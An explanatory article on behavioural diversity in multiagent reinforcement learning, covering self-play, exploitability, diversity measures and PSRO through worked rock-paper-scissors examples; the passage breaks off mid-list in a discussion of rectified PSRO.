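# Behavioural diversity in multiagent reinforcement learning: niche skills, systematic weaknesses and unfamiliar opponents

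## Self-play and the case for diversity

In multiagent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have used it to build very strong players of Go, poker, StarCraft and Dota 2, mostly by having the programs play against themselves. One worry is that agents trained this way can become very good at beating one another but stay bad at whatever none of them tries.

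Behavioural diversity is a proposed remedy. It is the extent to which the policies in a set play in substantially different ways. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021) made an unusually broad case for diversity in *Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems*. They argued that it keeps agents from repeatedly exploring the same behaviours, helps them find rare skills, removes weaknesses and prepares them for unfamiliar agents. Judging these claims requires some terms from game theory.

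### Learning against another learner

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent observes, acts and collects numerical rewards, and training adjusts its policy to increase the expected total. The environment may be random, but it does not adapt. When a second agent is also learning, the reward a policy earns depends on that agent's changing behaviour, so even an unchanged policy can get worse. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for this research, calls this dependence the main challenge of the field, because no agent can maximise its return in isolation.

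Self-play is an easy way to supply the other agent. The learner trains against its current version, and sometimes against past versions too. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the method vanilla self-play when the opponent is always the latest version. In fictitious self-play, the training program picks opponents at random from all the earlier versions, so a policy that beats only its immediate predecessor is likely to lose to some of them. The stored versions form a population, the set of policies from which training opponents come. Both methods are attractive because the opponent is about as strong as the learner, so the learner can nearly always learn something from the next game. TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts, learned through self-play in the 1990s.

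### What it costs to be predictable

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce the rest. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a payoff matrix. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player wins the other loses. It is also non-transitive, since paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors. For a game like StarCraft, researchers build the same kind of table with whole trained policies as the rows and columns, and fill it in by playing the policies against each other.

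A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent. Against a player who always chooses rock, it is paper, which wins 1 per game. Against a player who picks each move a third of the time, every reply wins, loses and ties equally often and averages 0. Two players who both do this are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Exploitability puts a number on the distance from that point. It is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy: 1 per game for always playing rock, 0 for the even mixture. (Conventions vary. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper. *OpenSpiel* averages the two gains and gets 1, while other papers add them and get 2.)

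Yang and colleagues illustrate the value of diversity with a player who stops playing only rock and mixes rock with scissors, so that paper can no longer exploit the player. With an even split, paper does average 0, but rock, the best response, ties half its games and wins the other half, so the player still loses an average of 0.5 per game. A player who uses all three moves, but plays scissors 60% of the time and the others 20% each, loses an average of 0.4 per game to an opponent who always plays rock. Using more moves helps here, but much less than playing them in the right proportions.

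Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee winning a lot. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000-round matches against 43 programs from two old programming competitions. Always playing rock lost all 1,000 rounds to the opponent that did best against it. Uniformly random play averaged 0.00 across the population, and its worst measured result was a loss of about 9 points, which they attribute to noise. Its expected score is zero against every opponent, so it cannot be exploited, but it also cannot exploit even an opponent that always plays rock. Greenberg, the program that had won the second competition, gained an average of 288 points per match by predicting its opponents' next moves, and no program in the population beat it by more than about 4 points on average.

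In a large game nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers estimate exploitability using the strongest attacker they can find. This estimate is a lower bound, and a low one may just mean that the attacker was weak. In the same study, the most damaging opponent already in the population beat each program by 316 points on average. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new learners specifically to beat each program, the average rose to 420.

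Many papers on games report neither figure and instead give Elo ratings, which assign each player a single number, as in chess. The predicted chance that player i beats player j is 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)), where r_i and r_j are their ratings, so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of games. The formula works if skill varies along a single dimension. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock. They found the same failure among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings. An agent's rating can also rise because someone adds more copies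 of an opponent it already beats. A rising Elo curve, on its own, is therefore weak evidence that an agent still beats its older opponents or would cope with unusual ones.

### From co-evolution to the auto-curriculum

The hope that opponents will improve by competing with each other predates deep learning. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used simulated evolution to design sorting networks for 16 numbers, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put the numbers in order. Fewer steps are better, and the best design then known used 60. With a fixed way of testing the networks, evolution did not get below 65 steps. Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored a point for every input that the neighbouring network failed to sort. The best network evolved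 this way used 61 steps.

Hillis gives two reasons for the improvement. Parasites concentrate on any flawed design that becomes common, which makes large numbers of networks less likely to converge on it. They also save computing time, because networks are no longer tested on inputs that nearly all of them can sort. The first reason concerns diversity and the second mostly efficiency. Hillis credits both but does not separate their effects, a problem that recurs with far larger systems.

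*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gave the general process its current name. An autocurriculum is the sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt. When one agent changes its strategy, the other's best response changes too, and learning that response sets the first agent a new task, so no engineer has to design the tasks. The paper illustrates this with a solitary player who must surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. Once the player learns to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the exercise into Go. The idea caught on quickly, and the term appears in the title of the hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

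Leibo and colleagues ask whether auto-curricula will generate enough diversity, and answer "Perhaps not." In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the sequence of challenges may be one that "endlessly chases its own tail", and agents that forget old policies can fall into similar loops elsewhere.

In the same year, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They note that self-play assumes an agent that beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones, which need not be true in a non-transitive game. "It is not enough to beat the agents you know", they write. Training also has to generate better opponents that behave in ways the learner has not met, which is already much of the 2021 argument.

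### The claim of 2021

Yang and colleagues published their case as a six-page position paper in the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference on autonomous agents. It reports no experiments of its own. The central claim takes up one sentence and contains four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Diversity stops agents from checking the same policies repeatedly.
2. It helps them discover niche skills, meaning abilities that pay off only in particular situations or against particular opponents.
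3. It helps them avoid systematic weaknesses.
4. It keeps their performance robust when they meet unfamiliar types of opponent at test time.

As support, the paper cites programs that had mastered StarCraft, Dota 2, hide-and-seek and Honour of Kings, a team battle game. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the success of these systems does not show which part of their training mattered. Their training did involve some kind of varied behaviour, but it also used different combinations of human play records, randomised environments and enormous amounts of computing.

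*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper with several of the same authors, does include experiments. It repeats the four claims in nearly the same words, except that "avoid systematic weaknesses" becomes "avoid being exploited". The experiments mainly measure exploitability, so their results bear most directly on the third claim. They cannot settle the fourth because, as the rock-paper-scissors programs show, a program can be safe against its worst opponent without scoring well against new ones.

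The position paper also uses "diversity" in two senses. One is the range of a player's own strategies, which matters in a non-transitive game because every strategy can be beaten by another. The other is the range of opponents the player meets in training, where "opponent" includes teammates. The paper's example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which a partner may or may not understand an indirect hint. An agent that has trained with only one sort of partner will misjudge the other sort. An agent with one rigid way of playing can still train against many varied opponents, so the second kind of diversity doesn't require the first. The first two claims are mostly about the range of the agents' own strategies, the fourth is mostly about the range of opponents, and the third could rest on either.

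A changing opponent is not necessarily a diverse one. The paper acknowledges that learning against other learners guarantees only that opponents will differ, and that mere differences can leave an agent cycling through strategies without improving. It also lists how to measure diversity as its first open problem, which is awkward for an argument that diversity is critical.

### Why driving

Yang and colleagues wanted the idea tested in autonomous driving because multiagent learning had few successes outside video games, and because driving conventions vary by place. In Pittsburgh, a few cars will turn left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green, while drivers elsewhere wait for yellow. A car that follows one convention can be dangerous where drivers expect the other. The paper attributes 86% of the 2018 crashes in California involving autonomous vehicles to the cars' conservative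 driving, with other vehicles rear-ending them (57%) or sideswiping them (29%).

On this account, simulators were part of the problem. The surrounding cars followed simple scripts or replayed recorded journeys, and a recorded car does not react when the car under test cuts in front of it. The authors proposed filling the simulated roads with varied, learned drivers. They recommended the simulator SMARTS, which Luo and Yang had helped to build, and ULTRA, a set of more than 100,000 left-turn scenarios that runs on it.

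It is reasonable to want diversity in driving, but driving is a strange test of this particular argument because it is largely cooperative. The supporting theory and the cited successes in StarCraft and hide-and-seek come from zero-sum competition, where exploitability is well defined. The paper lists the extension beyond zero-sum games as another open problem.

### What would count as evidence

A claim that a diverse population produces a better agent should specify which opponents the agent is better against. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of simulated predator and prey robots, distinguishes three kinds of progress, following earlier work by Thomas Miconi. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible ones. Agents can make local progress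 while cycling through the same strategies. Testing the first of the four claims therefore means playing new agents against their ancestors. Testing the fourth requires held-out opponents, which the agent never met in training, preferably from separate training runs so that they do not share its habits.

Diversity helps with niche skills if agents trained with it find a useful behaviour that agents trained without it miss. Testing for systematic weaknesses requires a serious effort to train a new attacker against the finished agent.

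Each of these claims also needs a test that removes the diversity, changes little else, and checks whether the agents start repeating themselves, miss the skill, regain the weakness or lose to the unfamiliar opponent. If the diverse population also had more computing time, better human examples or a more varied environment, any of those might explain the gain. Even a simple comparison can leave two possible explanations, as Hillis's parasites show.

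## What behavioural diversity is and how it is measured

Comparing a diverse population with a uniform one requires a measure of diversity, and researchers have not settled on one. They use "diversity" to mean several things that can vary separately, and their formulas give conflicting results even in simple cases. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through most of these disagreements exactly.

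### Different, random and diverse

Two policies can differ without being diverse. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of one player who chooses rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and another who chooses rock 98% and scissors 2%. Both almost always play rock, so paper does well against either.

A strict definition does not capture this. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways in which agents can differ: what they observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect it, what earns them rewards, and their policies. Under its definition, two agents' policies are heterogeneous if their action probabilities differ for even one observation, so the two rock players qualify. The definitions only establish that a difference exists, so the paper adds a distance for each kind to measure its size.

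Randomness is another thing that people call diversity. The usual measure is policy entropy:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and the sum runs over all actions. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks rock, about 0.06 for the 99% rock player, and 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) for one who picks each move a third of the time. Training programs often add a small bonus for entropy so that an agent keeps trying different actions. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that extra randomness often fails to improve a policy and can make learning much less efficient.

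Entropy also describes one policy at a time. If a population has three players, one who always picks rock, one paper and one scissors, it covers every move in the game, yet each player has an entropy of 0. Choosing one of these players at random is equivalent to choosing a move at random in a single round, but not in a longer game. A StarCraft player who chooses at random between an early attack and a slow build-up follows a sensible plan if they stick to the choice, but carries out neither plan if they choose again every second.

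In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish "behavioral diversity", which is variety in the states and actions that policies produce, from "response diversity", which is variety in their results against different opponents. Small differences in action can have large effects on results. In their maze example, a slightly different policy can earn a very different reward.

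Large differences in action can also have no effect on the score. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who always plays rock averages 0, and so does a player who mixes paper and scissors evenly, although the two never choose the same move. Their scores would differ against an opponent who always plays scissors, because the rock player would win every round and the other would lose an average of 0.5 per round. None of the earlier methods that Liu and colleagues compared took account of both kinds of diversity.

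### Measures from the payoff matrix

Response diversity starts from the payoff matrix M, in which each row lists one policy's scores against a set of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure called effective diversity:

pᵀ [M]₊ p

The vector p holds the weights that a Nash equilibrium gives to the members of the population when they play one another, and [M]₊ is the payoff matrix with every negative entry replaced by zero. Effective diversity is therefore the average amount one policy wins from another when both are drawn from the equilibrium mixture, counting losses as zero. For a population of rock, paper and scissors, each policy has a weight of a third and three of the nine pairings are wins, so the effective diversity is 1/3. For rock and paper it is 0, because paper beats rock and the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, which ties with itself.

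Effective diversity is therefore high when the strongest members of a population beat one another. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted the measure to exclude differences that don't change the outcome and agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". Perez Nieves and colleagues object that it leaves out weak policies, which may be good at some niche task or lead to something stronger later in training. They discuss a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the other three by 0.4. Adding that move to a population of the original three lowers its effective diversity from 1/3 to 0, because the equilibrium then uses only the new move. This result is sensible if variety only matters among the best policies, but poor if the others are still useful as training partners.

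Their own measure, expected cardinality, counts the whole population:

Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹), where L = M Mᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each entry of L compares two policies by multiplying their scores against each opponent and adding up the products. The entry is positive if the two policies tend to do well and badly against the same opponents, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly.

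Expected cardinality measures diversity using a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets in which similar items rarely appear together. Physicists developed the process to describe particles that repel each other. Expected cardinality is the average number of policies in a draw, so a population of distinct policies scores higher than one full of near-copies.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the payoffs are each policy's scores against all three moves, so rock's row is (0, −1, 1) and paper's is (1, 0, −1). The chance of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers it. For a single move, the determinant is the sum of its squared scores, which is 2. For rock and paper together, it is 2 × 2 − (−1) × (−1) = 3. For the empty subset, it is always 1.

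| Population | Empty draw | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Average size of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 2 | | | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Rock, rock | 1 | 2 + 2 | 0 | | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Rock, paper | 1 | 2 + 2 | 3 | | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 3 + 3 + 3 | 0 | 24/16 = 1.50 |

The duplicate adds so little because two identical policies have a determinant of 0 and are never drawn together. The whole gain of 0.13 comes from a lower chance of an empty draw (1/5 instead of 1/3), and even a thousand copies of rock would score less than 1.

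The full set scores 1.5, well below 3, for a related reason. The three rows of payoffs add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third, and a draw never contains all three. Expected cardinality cannot exceed the rank of M, which is 2 here. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others.

Perez Nieves and colleagues use two players, who choose rock 99% and 98% of the time, to show that rank can overstate diversity. If the first player is already in the population, adding the second doubles the rank from 1 to 2 but raises expected cardinality only from 0.66 to 0.79, about as much as adding an exact copy would.

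Even when the agents play the same way, the score depends on the payoff scale and the list of opponents, so a published diversity figure means little without both. If a win counted 10 points instead of 1, rock and paper together would score 1.99 instead of 1.25. If the members of the population played only one another, rock alone would score 0, because it can only tie with itself, and rock and paper together would score 1.

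Liu and colleagues take a geometric approach. Someone who owns several policies can also choose among them at random, which produces a weighted average of their payoff rows. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the rows, which Balduzzi and colleagues call the gamescape. For rock, paper and scissors it is a triangle with one move at each corner. The diversity of a new policy is the squared distance from its own payoff row, m, to the nearest point in the hull:

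min over β of ‖Mᵀβ − m‖²

The weights in β cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the population contains rock and paper, the nearest point to scissors is an even mix of the two. That mix scores (0.5, −0.5, 0) against rock, paper and scissors, while scissors scores (−1, 1, 0), so the squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The distance is 0 for a copy of an existing policy or any mixture of existing policies.

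This measure rates a candidate policy for a population, so it suits methods such as policy-space response oracles (PSRO) that add one policy at a time. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, object that the gamescape changes with the choice of opponents. They instead measure distance from the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the policies themselves. A higher score on any of these measures may or may not make a population harder to exploit.

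### Measures from states and actions

The alternative is to compare what the policies do instead of how they score. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses expected action variation. The researchers run games within each population to collect a sample of states, estimate every agent's action probabilities in those states, and average the total variation distance between agents' probabilities over all pairs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 1 between always playing rock and always playing paper, and 0.01 between the 99% and 98% rock players.

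Two policies might choose similar actions in the sampled states and still end up in very different parts of a game. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the combinations of states and actions that policies actually reach. A policy's occupancy measure, ρ, gives the share of play that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The diversity of a new policy π′ is:

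D(ρ(π′, opponents) ‖ ρ(current mixture, opponents))

D is an f-divergence, one of a standard family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The current mixture is the equilibrium mixture of the existing policies, and the opponents also play their equilibrium mixture. A policy scores highly if it leads to situations in the game that rarely occur under the current mixture.

Nobody can calculate this exactly in a large game, so Liu and colleagues approximate it by training one neural network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on the states and actions that the current mixture reaches. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar states and actions, so they give the new policy a reward bonus equal to the copy's error.

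Yao and colleagues point out that this approach compares the new policy only with the current mixture, which may leave out much of the population. In the rock and paper example, the equilibrium is all paper, so a second rock player would look completely new. Liu and colleagues combine this measure with distance from the convex hull, which would be 0 for the second rock player.

Some recent work uses the Vendi Score, which draws on the way ecologists count species. *VendiRL* (2025) defines it as follows:

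VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is a table of the similarities between n items and identical items have a similarity of 1. The score ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. *AutoQD* (2025) bases the similarities on the states and actions that policies visit, and treats the score as an effective population size. It also reports a version multiplied by the policies' average performance, so that a varied set of useless policies does not score highest.

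The Vendi Score treats copies differently from the measures above. If rock, paper and scissors count as completely dissimilar, a population with one player of each scores 3. Adding a second scissors player lowers the score to 2.83 because the population is less balanced. The same addition raises expected cardinality from 1.50 to 1.58 and leaves effective diversity at 1/3. A reported increase in diversity could therefore be an effect of the formula used.

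Another option is for the designer to decide which features of behaviour count. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by a short list of numbers, b, which might record how long each of a robot's feet touches the ground. They start from an objective for the whole population that combines these descriptions with each policy's performance, f:

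Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / ℓ²)

The first sum is total performance. The second runs over all pairs and subtracts a penalty for overlap, which is largest when two good policies behave alike. The constant ℓ sets how far apart two policies must be before the penalty fades. Two identical policies have the same total as one of them alone. This measure avoids rewarding differences the designer considers irrelevant, but it will miss any useful difference the designer didn't think to describe. The tasks are walking robots, Atari games and mathematical reasoning by language models, so there is no population of opponents to supply payoffs.

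### Equal scores and deliberate losses

Measures computed from the payoff matrix treat policies that score alike as the same policy, however differently they play. Balduzzi and colleagues intended this, and it seems right for differences that could never affect a result. But researchers only have results against the opponents they have tried. If those opponents always play rock, a player who always plays rock and one who mixes paper and scissors evenly get the same score on average, so the measures can't distinguish them. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that an agent that seems worse than the rest may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

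Comparing actions avoids this problem but counts many differences that don't matter. It would help if similarity in behaviour predicted similarity in results. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes an attempt to build a measure that does this for Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The researchers had already condensed each agent into a list of 128 numbers. They then trained a similarity measure on those lists to predict how closely two agents' payoffs would correlate. When they used it to help adapt to opponents, it scored 0.347, no better than the 0.351 of a simple off-the-shelf measure. They concluded that the lists lacked the necessary information.

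A policy can also look diverse because it loses in unusual ways. Suppose that players of rock-paper-scissors could forfeit, which loses to every move. A policy that always forfeits scores (−1, −1, −1) against rock, paper and scissors. Its squared distance from the convex hull of their scores is 3, and adding it to the population raises expected cardinality from 1.5 to 2.25, a larger increase than from adding scissors to rock and paper. A policy that beat all three moves would get the same values on both measures. Effective diversity, by contrast, stays at 1/3 when the forfeiting policy is added, because the equilibrium never uses a policy that always loses.

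This matters when an algorithm trains agents to increase the measure. Yao and colleagues warn that, without careful tuning, expanding the gamescape encourages a player to lose deliberately to get "diverse" payoffs. Liu and colleagues had noticed earlier that their response-diversity term pushes a policy towards worse results if it starts from a bad point, so they first train each new policy for reward and behavioural novelty, then add response diversity.

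The overlap penalty used by Hedayatian and colleagues has a related problem. It grows with performance, so a policy in a crowded group can improve the population's total by getting worse. The formula multiplies the incentive to perform well by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for every identical policy of equal quality. With three such policies it is −0.5, so training would push the policy to do its task badly. They found that negative coefficients made training extremely unstable and led to degenerate behaviour from which policies could not easily recover. Their final method fixes the coefficient at 1 and keeps only the part of the formula that pushes policies apart.

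These fixes limit how much the diversity measure can influence training. That is probably wise, but it makes the experiments harder to interpret. If a method with a diversity bonus does well, the schedule and the limits on the bonus may be part of the reason.

### Roles within a team

All of this concerns policies that serve as alternatives to one another or as opponents. Another body of research studies differences between teammates who act at the same time. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure these as the average distance between the policies of each pair of teammates:

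SND = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ d(i, j)

The team has n members, the sum runs over all pairs, and d(i, j) is the average gap between the actions that agents i and j would take given the same observations. This gap is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one agent's probability distribution over actions into the other's. It stays finite as the two policies concentrate their probability on different actions, whereas the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence goes to infinity.

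SND is calculated much like expected action variation, but it compares policies within one team, and the paper states that it does not train populations of agents. If all members of a team are equally far apart, adding a copy of one of them lowers the average distance. *Graph-SND* (2026) offers a sparse version for large teams, where the number of pairs grows quickly. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviours in use instead of the agents using them, because teammates may swap roles during a task. It gives an example of a team that counts as uniform under SND although its policies are diverse throughout.

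Teams with some division of labour can do much better than uniform ones. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained simulated soccer teams with a shared reward and fixed each team's SND at a chosen level. In uniform teams, where every player takes the same action given the same observation, everyone often ended up chasing the ball. Mixed teams learned to pass, and in five-a-side games one player became a goalkeeper, even though all the players were physically identical. When players could only dribble, the five-a-side mixed teams averaged a score of about 1, meaning they scored in nearly every match, against 0.75 for uniform teams.

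More diversity was not always better. In two-a-side games without kicking, an SND of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. In five-a-side games with kicking, players on teams with no diversity limit came to behave so differently from one another that they failed to learn the task.

The researchers also played their best mixed team against their best uniform team 10,000 times, and the mixed team won 50.6% of the matches. The other 49.4% includes both losses and draws, so the figure does not give the margin between the teams. The researchers suggest that the mixed team coped better with an unfamiliar opponent because its training data were more varied. This is plausible, but matches between two trained teams cannot show whether another pair would give the same result.

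Whether dividing up roles helps depends on the task. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) studies agents that divide their effort between several jobs. Suppose two agents have one unit of effort each, there are two jobs, and the team's reward is the lower of the two job scores. If a job's score is the largest effort that any one agent puts into it, specialists earn 1 and identical agents earn at most 0.5. If a job's score is the average effort instead, both kinds of team can earn 0.5, so specialising gains nothing. In the paper's learning experiments, the advantage of separate policies also disappeared when the agents had richer observations, because agents with identical policies could then tell their situations apart and act differently.

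None of this tests whether training against a diverse population of opponents produces better agents. The soccer teams trained against a hand-written opponent whose strength rose over time, not against a population. A team with a goalkeeper and several attackers may still play the same way in every match, so an opponent that learns to beat it can do so repeatedly. A payoff matrix represents that whole team as a single row. A collection of teams could offer much more variety to train against, even if the players within each team behave alike, as long as each team plays differently from the others.

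## How self-play repeats strategies

Yang and colleagues claim first that diversity stops agents from checking the same policies repeatedly. Their claim depends on the assumptions that many games contain cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, that a learner facing only its latest opponent can get stuck in such a cycle, and that more varied opponents would get it out.

All of this holds in games small enough to work out by hand, but it is harder to establish for large games. Even in a small game, a method that aims directly at diversity can do worse than one that simply keeps old opponents.

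### Rankings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a transitive game, as they strictly define it, every strategy has a rating, and the score between two strategies is the difference between their ratings. In a cyclic game, every strategy averages zero against the full set, so wins against some strategies come with equal losses to others.

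To split a payoff matrix, take the average of each row as that strategy's rating. The differences between ratings form the transitive part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) provide a convenient example in *Pipeline PSRO*. Their game, RPS-X, is the version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, X, that beats each of the others by 0.4:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | X | Average |
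|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

The ratings give X a lead of 0.4 over every other move. Subtracting that lead leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with X tying against everything. X is the best move because nothing beats it, but the other moves can win by more. Paper beats rock by 1, while X beats rock by only 0.4.

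Yang and colleagues cite this kind of decomposition as a reason to want diversity, but a game can have a cyclic part even when there is no cycle for a learner to get stuck in. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 1. Self-play would soon arrive at A and stay there. The ratings of A, B and C are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which predict that A beats C by 4/3. The actual margin is only 1, so in the cyclic part C beats A by 1/3.

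The split between transitive and cyclic parts also depends on which strategies are included. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no transitive part, but if rock is listed twice, paper gets a rating of 0.25 and scissors −0.25, even though the rules have not changed. The theorem shows that cycles are normal in games. Whether they trap a learner depends on their size and on how opponents are chosen during training.

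### Three ways to choose opponents

Suppose a learner starts with rock in RPS-X, and each round of training finds the exact best response to its opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the latest strategy. In fictitious self-play, it is a random choice from all the strategies so far, counting repeats. In PSRO, it is the equilibrium mixture of the population.

| Round | Self-play: opponent → reply | Fictitious self-play: opponents → reply | PSRO: opponents → reply |
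|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock → paper | Rock → paper | Rock → paper |
| 2 | Paper → scissors | 1/2 rock, 1/2 paper → paper | Paper → scissors |
| 3 | Scissors → rock | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper → X | 1/3 each of rock, paper, scissors → X |
| 4 | Rock → paper | 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper, 1/4 X → X | X → X |

Self-play never finds X because, although X would beat each opponent in turn, an ordinary move always beats that opponent by more. The learner wins every round, but by round 4 it is training against rock again.

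Fictitious self-play stops repeating the same sequence of strategies because it keeps old opponents in the mixture. In round 2, paper earns more than X (0.5 against 0.4), so the learner picks paper again. With two copies of paper in the mixture, paper and scissors each earn 1/3 in round 3, while X earns 0.4. From then on X is always the best reply, and its share of the stored strategies grows towards 1.

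PSRO instead trains each new strategy against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so round 2 is the same as in self-play. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium is an even mixture of the three. Against that mixture, rock, paper and scissors each average 0, while X averages 0.4, so X is added next. Nothing beats X, so training can stop there.

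Fictitious self-play finds X without ever playing against scissors. It needs only rock and paper in suitable proportions, which is less than the argument's "diverse set" suggests. PSRO needs all three ordinary moves, but it collects them without using any measure of diversity, because each new policy is a response to the current equilibrium.

This example assumes that the learner always chooses the most profitable reply. A learner that accepted any winning reply might happen to choose X and would then have no reason to switch. Reinforcement learning also changes a policy gradually and seldom finds an exact best response, so self-play in a large game may not cycle this neatly.

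### PSRO in a large game

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The "oracle" in the name is any procedure that finds a good response, which in practice means a full run of reinforcement learning. For a symmetric game, where both players can draw on the same population, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a single policy, usually one that acts at random.
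2. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the average scores in a payoff matrix.
3. Use the matrix to give each policy a weight, such as its probability in a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn according to those weights.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, which reduces a problem with several learners to ordinary reinforcement learning with one. The weights in step 3 determine the algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the self-play in the table above, and equal weights give fictitious play. Nash weights give an approximate version of double oracle, an older algorithm that computes exact best responses.

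Yao and colleagues prove that PSRO reaches an equilibrium of a finite game in finitely many rounds, assuming exact best responses. If the best responses are approximate, PSRO can stop early because training failed to find a winning strategy that exists.

Lanctot and colleagues also avoided pure Nash weights, because a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in parts of the game that those opponents never reach. They gave every stored policy a minimum chance of selection, even those with no weight in the equilibrium. This adds variety but reduces the focus on the strongest opponents.

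### When a method designed for diversity misses X

Balduzzi and colleagues made a different criticism of PSRO, that it stops too soon. Once a population can reproduce an equilibrium, no new policy can beat the mixture, even if many other strategies in the game would be useful against weaker opponents. Their alternative, rectified PSRO, trains a new version of each policy that has positive weight in the equilibrium, but only against the policies it already beats or ties with. The aim is for agents to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses".

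One geometric argument for ignoring weaknesses uses rock-paper-scissors. Training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, and if every policy is trained this way, the population becomes more uniform. Training rock to win by more against scissors instead pushes it away from the other policies.

On RPS-X, McAleer and colleagues show that this rule fails. Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors, as PSRO does. At that point the equilibrium gives each move a third of the weight, and rectified PSRO trains three new strategies:

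- Rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. The best response is rock, which earns 0.5, while X earns 0.4.
- Paper trains against paper and rock, and the best response is paper.
- Scissors trains against scissors and paper, and the best response is scissors.

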